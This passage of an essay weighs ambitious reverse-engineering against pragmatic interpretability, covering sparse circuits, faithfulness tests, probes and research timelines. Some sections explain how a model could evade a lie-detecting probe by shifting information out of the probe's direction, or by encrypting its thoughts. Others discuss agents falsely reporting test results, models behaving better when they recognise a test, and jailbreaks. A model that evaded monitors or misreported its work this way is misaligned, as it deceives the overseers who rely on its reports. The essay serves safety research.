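How much knowledge carries over from one network to another depends on what Olah calls universality, the extent to which the same features and circuits recur in different networks. He asks readers to imagine a world in which the anatomies of different animal species were completely unrelated. Biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. If networks were like that, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If features do recur, each one that researchers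 identify helps them understand future models. Olah reports that many features recur across vision models. Language models are harder to study in this way because superposition obscures their structure.

The DeepMind team replies that someone who expects future AI to be very different from today's should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety work, including much of mechanistic interpretability. The team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. It accepts that more foundational work may be reasonable for people who disagree, and suggests topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition.

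This reply weakens the case for some ambitious projects more than others. A complete description of one network's circuits could become obsolete as quickly as a steering vector. A general theory of how networks store concepts would probably last longer, but nobody can be sure beforehand which findings will generalize.

### Signals that a model can learn to hide from

One commenter on Gao's essay gives a different argument for fundamental understanding. Many practical approaches to AI safety find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which also rewards a model for hiding the signal.

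Suppose a developer has a probe that gives a high score, *s(a) = w · a + b*, when the coding agent's report about its tests is false. She trains the agent to maximise

*reward − λs(a)*,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by reporting honestly. But the probe measures activations only along the direction *w*. If training shifts the information that no test ran into a direction perpendicular to *w*, the score stops responding to it, and the agent can make false reports without a penalty. The formula doesn't favour honesty over this kind of concealment.

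The commenter thinks this limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can become. Developers can slow the problem by using the signal to choose between training methods instead of training on it. For example, choosing the best of 16 finished models gives the signal only as much influence as four yes-or-no decisions, since 2⁴ = 16, while training on the signal lets it influence every update to the model's weights.

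Ambitious interpretability might ultimately achieve more than practical projects. Researchers who understood a model could work out why a signal was failing and fix the cause. Their signals might also be harder to evade under the same pressure. Another commenter adds that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test people devised.

The argument is strongest for methods that developers use during training. An audit such as the one on Sonnet 4.5 doesn't directly reward a model for hiding, but developers would create some pressure to hide if they kept changing the training until the audit found nothing. Ambitious methods might not escape the problem either. A model that learned to evade a probe might also become harder to reverse-engineer, and an incomplete explanation could leave out the part that changed. The commenter claims only that ambitious methods may be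 more robust.

### How to measure understanding

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs good feedback, but he thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Researchers have no precise definition of full understanding, but they don't have one for AGI either, and they have still measured rapid progress in what AI can do. He suggests two broad kinds of measure, one for individual features and one for circuits.

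The measure for features tests whether a written explanation can replace the activations it describes:

1. A researcher picks a component and explains when it is active, for example "inside quotation marks".
2. A person or a language model reads new text and uses only the explanation to predict how active the component will be at each token.
3. The researcher runs the original model on the text, with the predicted activations in place of the real ones.
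4. She measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

This is much stricter than looking at the twenty texts on which a component is most active, because the explanation also has to be right when the component is weakly active or inactive. Small errors can also add up. An increase in loss of 0.001 from replacing one component would go unnoticed, but if the errors added together, replacing 5,000 components would raise the loss by 5, and the correct next token would typically get less than 1% of its former probability.

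The measure for circuits is faithfulness, which concerns whether a proposed circuit *C* really accounts for the behaviour. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activation of every part outside it with that part's average:

*aᵢ → āᵢ for every i outside C*.

If the model still performs the task, the circuit is sufficient. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers replace only the activations inside *C*. If it is, the model should then fail.

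The result depends on which texts researchers use for the average. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects, for example, handles sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. An average over sentences of this form still contains whatever they have in common, such as the fact that someone is giving something to someone, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that information. An average over all kinds of text removes most of it, so the circuit has to compute more itself. Gao's group used this stricter version.

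Causal scrubbing is stricter still, because it also tests what researchers claim about the parts inside the circuit. Suppose they claim that one channel carries only information about whether a piece of text in a program opened with a single or double quotation mark. The model should then still close the quotation correctly when they replace the channel's activation with one from any other program that used the same mark. They make many random swaps of this kind throughout the network. If performance falls, their account is wrong or incomplete.

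Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao knows of, so he thinks progress means getting results on steadily stricter measures. But few people want to write a paper that meets a stricter standard, because the circuit it describes may look no more impressive than the last one. Gao's solution is for the field to value rigour more.

The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as it would any other approach. Its experience with SAEs gives it good reason to distrust measures that don't involve a task. Gao's measure for features is better than reconstruction error in one respect, since a good score requires an explanation that people can understand. But it has a similar weakness, because nobody knows how high the score must be for a researcher to tell whether a model is scheming.

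### Sparse circuits from 2022 to 2026

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with the circuit for indirect objects, which used over 1,500 attention channels. His group's circuits for similar behaviours use about 250 times fewer parts, and he says people can often fully understand one with a day's work.

The group achieved this by training models in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also includes a fairer comparison, in which sparse and dense models predict text about equally well and the sparse models' circuits are, on average, roughly 16 times smaller. The much larger difference from the 2022 circuit probably also reflects differences in the models, the behaviours and the way researchers found the circuits. The new circuits also passed the test of necessity, because performance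 fell severely when the researchers removed only a circuit's few parts.

The sparse models are trained from scratch, so the group also looked for a way to connect them with ordinary models. It trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" between the two, which are linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's. The training requires good text prediction even when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. Gao guesses that researchers will be able to extend the method to explain existing models, perhaps by using bridges on a narrow range of text.

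Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough at the scale of the most advanced systems. Gao accepts that sparse circuits can't reach that scale by themselves. He hopes they will lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it will teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

He also admits that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits his group isolated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines this problem by scoring individual weights across whole networks. It tests a sparse model trained on code by Gao's group, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero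 weights in the sparse models are interpretable on their own. This is encouraging, but the paper points out that a single weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so understanding what it does in one may not explain what it does in others.

*AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post that links to both Gao's essay and the DeepMind post, has a subtitle that describes "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters". GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, nearly 80,000 times as many. It may be possible to interpret the *AlgZoo* models, but ambitious interpretability evidently has unfinished work even at this scale. One commenter on Gao's essay wants to start with small models, fully understanding those with one layer before moving on to two and then four.

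### Could anyone understand a whole network?

Another commenter on the essay thinks full understanding is out of reach if it means that one person can answer any question about an AI system. The commenter argues that the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and nobody can hold it all in their head.

Gao could set a weaker goal, that a person be able to answer any particular question given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires knowing about the whole network. Gao could weaken the goal further and ask only for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks it is difficult in practice because of self-repair and "negative heads", attention heads that work against the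 answer other parts of the network support. The commenter also wonders why anyone would call such a modest goal ambitious.

In the same discussion, a mathematician raises the related possibility that researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of a model's data even if no single explanation covers all of them.

Olah hopes that networks are organised well enough for people to understand them without memorising every part. Features often come in families. For example, a language model may have many neurons that each respond to one word in one language, and a researcher can understand them as a group. He compares this to understanding a large database through its structure, without reading every entry. Nanda's team agrees that networks have some clear structure, but thinks they also have a long tail of messy rules of thumb that affect performance. In its view, researchers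 have had their successes with the clear structure and have made little progress on the rules of thumb.

The missing part matters most for Olah's ultimate goal of supporting claims such as "a model will never lie", because a single overlooked rule of thumb could make such a claim false. He calls this goal highly speculative. Explaining why a model gave one false report requires much less understanding.

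Gao says that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying. The commenter who called the goal unattainable still likes most of the research aimed at it, because that research seems especially likely to give researchers new capabilities and to remain useful for very different systems. The two may therefore mostly agree about what to work on next.

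### Bau's telescope

David Bau makes a case for curiosity that doesn't depend on safety. He sorts his lab's work by three aims: detecting when an AI's output differs from what it "thinks", helping people keep learning and understanding in a world full of AI, and answering scientific questions about thought and meaning. Bau considers the second aim the most important, but his essay uses a story about Venetian glass to defend the third.

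In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Bau calls this "pragmatic glassmaking" and is grateful for it, since he would be nearly blind without glasses. In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on an instrument that combined lenses to make distant things look near. Galileo heard about it the following June and built his own within days, without having seen one. He soon increased the magnification from three times to twenty by grinding Murano glass. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary because they saw the military value.

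Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, though he had no practical reason to. He saw the moons of Jupiter, which gave him direct evidence for Copernicus's view that the Earth is one planet among several. Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment because people have a second example of rational thought for the first time, and they can take it apart. They can now investigate questions about belief, meaning and agency that used to belong to philosophy, and he thinks they should do so even without a practical reason.

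A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had wrestled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, revised the essay, and said he wasn't advising anyone to spend their days on random musings. Another reader suggested that people become curious when they see a chance of a definite answer.

These exchanges bring Bau closer to Nanda's DeepMind team. An exploration with an important question and an observation that could settle it is much like the kind the team recommends. The remaining difference is that Bau doesn't require the question to have a practical use. The team accepts that a North Star matters less to people seeking scientific understanding, but still thinks they should test their ideas on objective tasks.

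Bau's story also shows that curiosity-driven research can depend heavily on practical work. Galileo could build a good telescope because people had learned to make good lenses for spectacles. The story supports doing both kinds of work, but it doesn't show how many researchers should do each.

### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's reasoning in a comment on its post. He thinks asking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He offers what he calls a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify in advance a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had devised them.

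Ngo later distinguished scientific work from engineering. Engineering might make AI models safer, but he wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution will work. He worries that pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering and may drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Work to stop models from behaving differently when tested, for example, could serve either purpose. He thinks mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed agents, are roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good.

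Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team credits with reaching many of its conclusions long before it did, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticising. He said that monitoring a model's reasoning or putting controls around it could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo answered that this means relying on luck, and that engineering can easily do harm. Shah agreed that any part of AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he thought scientific work was less likely to. He still expects engineering to reduce the risk substantially overall.

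Ngo and Nanda's team disagree mainly about how much to rely on methods that might work but that nobody can verify in advance. Ngo's historical examples don't settle this, because Newton and Darwin are famous for having succeeded, and we don't know how many equally curious people found nothing. Nanda's team says the hard part is identifying great ideas, not persevering with them.

Another commenter asked whether the same open-ended curiosity had driven the development of AI, and so created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning put this effort on hold in favour of measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to fit such an explanation to events afterwards.

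Even if Ngo is right, researchers still have to choose between questions. Olah thinks that in a young field they should follow their taste, including their sense of beauty, because nobody yet knows enough to work backwards from safety goals. A participant in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposes that research doesn't need a careful theory of change, but should have either some empirical grounding, such as improving performance on a task, or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful.

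### Did induction heads pay off?

Interpretability research may also have produced an unplanned benefit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED. Orgad and colleagues make a similar claim about Mamba, another state space model.

Research on induction heads could plausibly have shown designers of state space models which ability their models most needed to recover. Induction heads can copy from anywhere in a text because attention lets a model look back at every earlier token. A state space model instead carries forward a fixed-size summary, so it can copy only what remains in that summary.

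However, Potts makes the claim in a single clause and doesn't trace any particular design decision to this research, so the example may not meet Orgad and colleagues' standard for an action. Designers might also have found the weakness by testing whether their models could repeat a phrase from earlier in a text. Induction heads are therefore a reasonable example of research influencing design, but weaker evidence that the improvements depended on understanding them.

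Potts gives a more direct example from 2013. Zeiler and Fergus developed a new way to see what an image classifier was responding to, then used it to find a classifier with the best results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

These examples made AI more capable, which Segerie counts as a possible harm. Potts says he still doesn't have a success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals played a part. Potts was writing in August 2025, before the audit of Sonnet 4.5, but that audit would have added little support for ambitious interpretability because it needed so little understanding of the model.

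He nevertheless defends the field's long-term goals. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he says, he would for now rely on large, diverse teams to red-team its behaviour. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

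## What is the case for putting useful tools first?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to have full understanding of networks as its guiding goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that it is, in a strictly technical sense, giving up on that goal.

The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and it can't rule out that such work will succeed with more time and investment. It thinks reverse-engineering should be one of several approaches. Researchers can be useful without fully understanding a model. People who understood very little of one have already used its internals to make it safer or easier to test, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also thinks that the next person to join the field or change direction within it will probably do more good on a task grounded in safety. Someone could accept all this and still consider ambitious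 interpretability the field's most valuable research, provided that enough people were already doing it.

### Obstacles to taking a network apart

The team is pessimistic for several technical reasons. One is superposition, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. The team is especially worried about cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute one concept. A researcher who studies one layer at a time then sees only fragments of the concept and may not recognize any of them.

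SAEs were supposed to deal with superposition, but they leave an approximation error. When researchers train larger SAEs, they find concepts that the smaller ones missed, so the error contains some of what the model represents, not only harmless interference between overlapping directions.

Self-repair makes explanations harder to test. Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to a model's score for the right answer, but when a researcher switches it off, another head adds 1.5 points more than usual. The score falls by only 0.5, so she concludes that the first head hardly matters. She could look for backups by switching off heads in pairs, but 1,000 heads make 499,500 pairs, and a third head may also compensate.

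Models have also become harder to reverse-engineer because people now use them as agents. Most techniques trace how a model computes its next token. An agent picks that token partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process thousands of times. The random choice breaks gradient-based techniques, which track how small changes carry through the computation. A coding agent also runs commands, and their results come from programs outside the network. If an agent falsely reports its test results, the full explanation might include an unlucky choice of word, a misleading error message ten turns later and a summary that left the message out.

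Reverse-engineering may still be possible. Superposition and approximation error are problems for present techniques, and Gao's sparse models are one attempt to avoid them. Long agentic behaviour is a more basic problem, because even a perfect account of how a network produces one token would leave much of the false report unexplained.

### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda described his own change of mind on the 80,000 Hours podcast. When he entered the field, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable. Then he came across Olah's work on image models, which had neurons that detected curves. Later he studied a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. By examining its weights, he found that it had learned to represent numbers as waves and combine them with trigonometric identities such as

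*cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y*.

Nobody had designed this method. It seemed possible that researchers could understand everything important in a language model in the same way.

Nanda still thinks it was right to see how far the ambitious vision of interpretability could go, but says it hasn't worked out very well. He used to see a low chance that interpretability is an "incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it is a "medium big deal". This needn't mean that the work is worth less. For example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 is worth 5 on average, while a 60% chance of a benefit of 10 is worth 6. Nanda told Wiblin that he wasn't sure the expected value of entering the field had fallen substantially.

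He has given up on using interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers would have to understand so much of the model that the rest was too small to contain any deception. He doesn't expect any other kind of safety research to provide this guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards instead.

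If three safeguards each miss 20% of deceptive acts, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same act only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Real safeguards are unlikely to be independent, since a model that can fool one may be able to fool the others. But a mediocre tool can still add a lot of protection if it catches acts that the others miss. Methods that use a model's internals may catch such acts because they don't rely on what the model writes.

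### Casper's engineering standard

Stephen Casper argued for useful tools in a series of posts in 2023, and the DeepMind team credits him with making some of its points first. He wanted researchers to judge interpretability tools by what engineers can do with them. This standard makes it much harder to count a plausible explanation of a neuron as a success, because someone has to use it to find or fix a problem.

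Benchmarks such as AxBench and AuditBench have since made this standard easier to apply. On both, the best tools that use model internals have mostly performed worse than methods that need only text.

Results from actual engineering work are better. Anthropic has used steering in its audits, Rakuten runs SAE probes, and an attribution graph helped explain why Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a geometry problem. Only the graph traces a computation through the network. In the other two examples, engineers detected or changed something in the activations without knowing how the model computed it. By Casper's standard, working with internals has so far been more successful than reverse-engineering them.

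### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the bottom-up approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt the mechanistic interpretability programme itself. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, they argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce patterns that no single part shows. Scientists usually study those patterns directly. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons.

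Another argument for putting useful tools first is that any short explanation of an advanced model has to leave something out. The model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that did the same job. A short explanation will probably omit the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

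This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against an explanation of one thing it did. A researcher who wants to know why an agent misreported its tests on one occasion can ignore almost all of the model's knowledge.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed people:

- **Feature visualisation**, which Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows what activates a neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers or other recognisable things, but many respond to several unrelated features.
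- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values, so the maps may reveal little about what it has learned.
- **Single neurons in BERT**, an early language model, seemed to have clear meanings. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but it vanished when they switched to another dataset.
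- **A circuit in Chinchilla**, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months of intensive work to find. The parts that the researchers identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That was already too harsh in May 2025. By then, Schut and colleagues had taught grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, and teams with an SAE had uncovered the hidden goal in the auditing game. The conclusion looks even harsher now, after the work on Sonnet 4.5. But their list shows how often a convincing picture has failed a simple control, and researchers have since found the same weakness in tests of SAEs.

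Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns to control the model. Probes and steering vectors work in much the same way, so the recent successes support this half of their argument. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering himself, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He and Hiscott claim that it has made models unlearn dangerous concepts, but Nanda thinks current unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge without removing it.

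They also point out that models often behave the same overall after someone removes whole layers, and infer that individual components reveal little. Self-repair could also explain this. If other layers compensate for a missing one, that layer may still have been doing something specific that researchers could understand.

Wiblin put a similar objection to Nanda two months after the essay appeared. Nanda answered that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet many cancer treatments depend on understanding cells. He also said that networks differ from physical systems, because no atom corresponds to economic forces in wartime Britain, while a language model sometimes has a direction for something equally abstract. Nanda has become less confident that he can predict which level of description will be useful, so he wants people to study several. This is a good reason not to abandon the bottom-up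 approach, but directions for abstract concepts are also what Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study.

The two sides disagree most about resources. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it won't work. Nanda asked listeners not to draw that conclusion from his change of mind.

They may also disagree about whether the original bet was a mistake. In a comment on the DeepMind post, a long-standing critic of the field wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship". Another commenter accepted that researchers overvalue theory but thought a few people and ideas have far more influence than the rest. If so, it can make sense to fund an ambitious idea that will probably fail, and the failure alone doesn't show that the bet was a mistake.

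### Does mechanistic interpretability have to succeed completely?

One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* shares these doubts but concludes that mechanistic interpretability, in the narrow sense of working upward from neurons and circuits, probably has to achieve very ambitious aims to be useful at all. For example, simpler methods that start from the whole model may give some evidence about whether it behaves well only to hide other goals. The commenter sees no easy way for a partial set of circuits to compete with these methods.

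To meet this standard, researchers would need to be able to understand almost any randomly chosen part of a network very well. The commenter measures understanding by training compute. If researchers understand 90% of a model, they should be able to use their explanation to build one that works as well as the original would have with only 90% of its training compute.

This is far stricter than it sounds, because the last part of training improves a model only slightly. Suppose the loss is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is training compute. Using 10% less compute then raises the loss by only about 0.5%. An SAE that raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.35 may "recover" 95% of the loss by the usual measure, but the result is only as good as a model trained with about 11% of the compute.

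The explanation would also be enormous. The commenter expects human concepts to make it at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation would still be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody would read all of it, but people could search it for answers to particular questions. This goal avoids part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, since it doesn't require anyone to compress a terabyte into a paragraph.

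The commenter thought researchers were very far from this goal, because their explanations worked badly even for parts they had carefully chosen. That is still broadly true, even of Gao's sparse models outside the circuits his group isolated.

If the commenter is right, a modest amount of bottom-up work is a poor compromise, and researchers should either aim for near-complete success or use other methods. Anthropic's audits provide some evidence against this, since an incomplete attribution graph and a few SAE components both gave researchers useful leads. These are only two cases, and researchers did not show in either that the model was safe, but the audits suggest that partial results can be useful for smaller questions.

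### When the task itself is the goal

Pragmatic interpretability is easy to confuse with applied interpretability, where the real task is itself the goal. Rakuten's filter for personal information succeeds if it works at a reasonable cost, regardless of what happens with AGI. Nanda's team values the same result as evidence about a method, and cites it as an interesting counterpoint to its own poor results with SAE probes.

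Probes also suit monitoring for misuse because they are cheap to run. Nanda pointed out that a monitor that cost as much to run as Gemini would double the budget Google needs. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin notes that a language model monitor might cost 100 times as much as a probe.

Probes may also work where a model's own refusals fail. In the DeepMind experiments on harmful requests, jailbreaks often got the model to help, but its activations still contained the information that the request was harmful. The jailbreak had only stopped this information from leading to a refusal, so a probe on an earlier layer could detect the harmful request.

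Wiblin had understood that the probe detected harmful intentions 99.9% of the time, and Nanda warned that people would be more impressed by this than they should be. The figure was an AUROC of 0.999, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, not the share of harmful requests it detects. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe flags 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms will be false.

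The probe could still be very useful, because the company could have a more accurate but more expensive monitor check only the about 1,100 flagged requests instead of the full million. An engineer who judged the probe only by its false alarms would overlook this.

Misuse monitors also face people who are trying to defeat them. In July 2025 Nanda considered it a crucial open question whether probes would hold up in production, because few people had been able to attack them. He was encouraged by Hoagy Cunningham's work at Anthropic, which had shown that probes worked well on frontier models, even for requests about serious bioweapons or cybercrime. Rakuten's filter is weaker evidence on this question, since its users have no obvious reason to disguise their addresses.

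A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that if Sonnet 4.5 behaves better when it recognises a test, Anthropic could steer the released model towards thinking that it is always being tested. This would use a tool from the audit to improve the product directly. But the model would still have an underlying tendency to misbehave, so its good behaviour would depend on the steering continuing to work.

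Pragmatic researchers use present models to prepare for future ones, so they have the additional worry that their results may not carry over. Another commenter supported the focus on tasks but doubted that ordinary present-day problems are the best tests of methods. Starting a model's answer for it can reveal secrets today, but a more capable model might detect the trick. A test on current models could therefore rank this method above one that uses the model's internals, and the ranking might later reverse. The commenter suggested training model organisms to recognise the trick and repeating the comparison. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that model organisms are good for testing a narrow prediction like this, but preferred real models wherever they already show the problem.

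### Are too many people doing ambitious work?

The team's claim about the marginal researcher depends partly on how many people already work on each approach. If the value of an approach grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *V = k ln n*, where *k* represents how promising the approach is, then one more person adds about *k / n*. The next researcher should then choose the less promising approach if it has few enough people that its *k / n* is higher.

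The team finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its impression is that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven basic science to pragmatic work. But not all basic science is reverse-engineering, and the team isn't sure how many people pursue it.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives rough estimates in full-time equivalents, which count two people working half-time as one.

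| Area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |

At first sight, these figures support the team. The midpoints are 150 for reverse engineering and 45 for pragmatic interpretability, so by the formula, reverse engineering would have to be more than 3.3 times as promising as pragmatic interpretability to be the better choice for the next researcher.

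But the pragmatic category leaves out much of the work that the team would call pragmatic. The reviewers classified Casademunt and Juang's fine-tuning project and Hua's work on evaluation awareness as activation engineering. If the last four rows of the table all count as pragmatic, their combined range is 110–310, with a midpoint of 210. Reverse engineering would then be the less crowded approach, and the next researcher should choose it even if it were only about three-quarters as promising. Adding sparse coding to the ambitious side brings that side's midpoint to 225, roughly equal to the pragmatic side's.

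The categories also overlap. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the same ten names under pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability", and one of the ten, Lee Sharkey, also appears under reverse engineering. The reviewers put AlphaZero's chess concepts and a paper on auditing agents under reverse engineering, although both had practical aims. They say they aren't specialists in almost any of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The estimates date from December 2025, too early to include many people who changed direction because of the DeepMind post.

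So the estimates can't show that ambitious work has too many people. They fit better with Nanda's separate claim that interpretability attracts a disproportionate share of safety researchers. The reviewers put chain-of-thought monitoring at 10–100 full-time equivalents, and the top of that range equals their lowest estimate for reverse engineering.

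## How does the time left before more powerful AI change the choice?

Research can make a powerful AI system safer only if researchers finish it and developers adopt it before that system is in use. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants its work to help within about ten years. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also gives extra weight to work that would help sooner, because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years. The team considers this early arrival the most important scenario to influence. It is also one of the easiest to study, since today's models will resemble AGI more closely if AGI arrives soon.

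### Putting a date into the calculation

Suppose a researcher can build a lie detector for coding agents or work on a general theory of how networks store concepts. The detector takes two years, has an 80% chance of working and would be worth 10. The theory takes 12 years, has a 20% chance of working and would be worth 100. The expected value of each is

*V = P(T > t) × p × b*,

where *T* is the time until powerful AI arrives, *t* is the time the project takes, *p* is its chance of success and *b* is its benefit.

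If she thinks there is a 90% chance of having at least two years and a 25% chance of having at least 12, the detector is worth 7.2 and the theory 5. If she thinks the chances are 99% and 80%, the detector is worth 7.9 and the theory 16. Expecting little time favours auditing the next release, building monitors that need little compute and keeping the chain of thought readable, while expecting more time makes it reasonable to work on superposition, sparse circuits and the complete explanation of small models.

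Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree widely about the date, so she may not want to rely on a single forecast. If she gives equal weight to the two forecasts in the example, the theory is worth 10.5 and the detector 7.6, so being unsure about the date doesn't automatically favour the quick project. But she is probably just as unsure about the theory's 20% chance of success, and if the true figure is 10%, the detector is worth more.

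Nanda's team would question that 20%. It is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones, and thinks research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. It would want feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. Someone confident that AGI is decades away can therefore reject the team's urgency and still accept its advice about proxy tasks.

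Richard Ngo's objection to the ten-year limit is partly psychological. He asks readers to imagine the sense of scarcity and tension Newton or Darwin would have felt if they had considered only plans they thought would work within ten years. The formula leaves this out because it compares projects that a researcher has already thought of, while a deadline may also affect which ideas occur to her.

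### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a check-up for AI, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again to see whether the change had worked.

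He said he would bet strongly on the field having the scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would arrive too late for the first of these systems. He therefore wanted many more people to work on interpretability. He also supported export controls on chips, because a lead of one or two years over China would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

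Anthropic set an earlier goal for interpretability, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is a lower standard than a full scan, but still a high one. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million SAE components in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The components found would then be about 3% of the total.

Results published since then show that the goal is difficult. On AuditBench's hardest targets, no tool of any kind improved much on ordinary chat, although Anthropic may have better tools than the public ones. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that attempts to use maps of a model's concepts for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. It still describes the field as exciting again, because researchers have stopped hoping for one technique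 that does everything.

Amodei doesn't consider the race all-or-nothing, because each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. His argument is therefore a reason to work faster, but it doesn't favour either ambitious or pragmatic interpretability. The 2025 results that encouraged him most were about circuits, while the audits that followed relied mainly on steering.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

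The arguments so far are based on the assumption that people do the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and AI already does some research with little human help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported earlier in 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

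Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

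For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)*.

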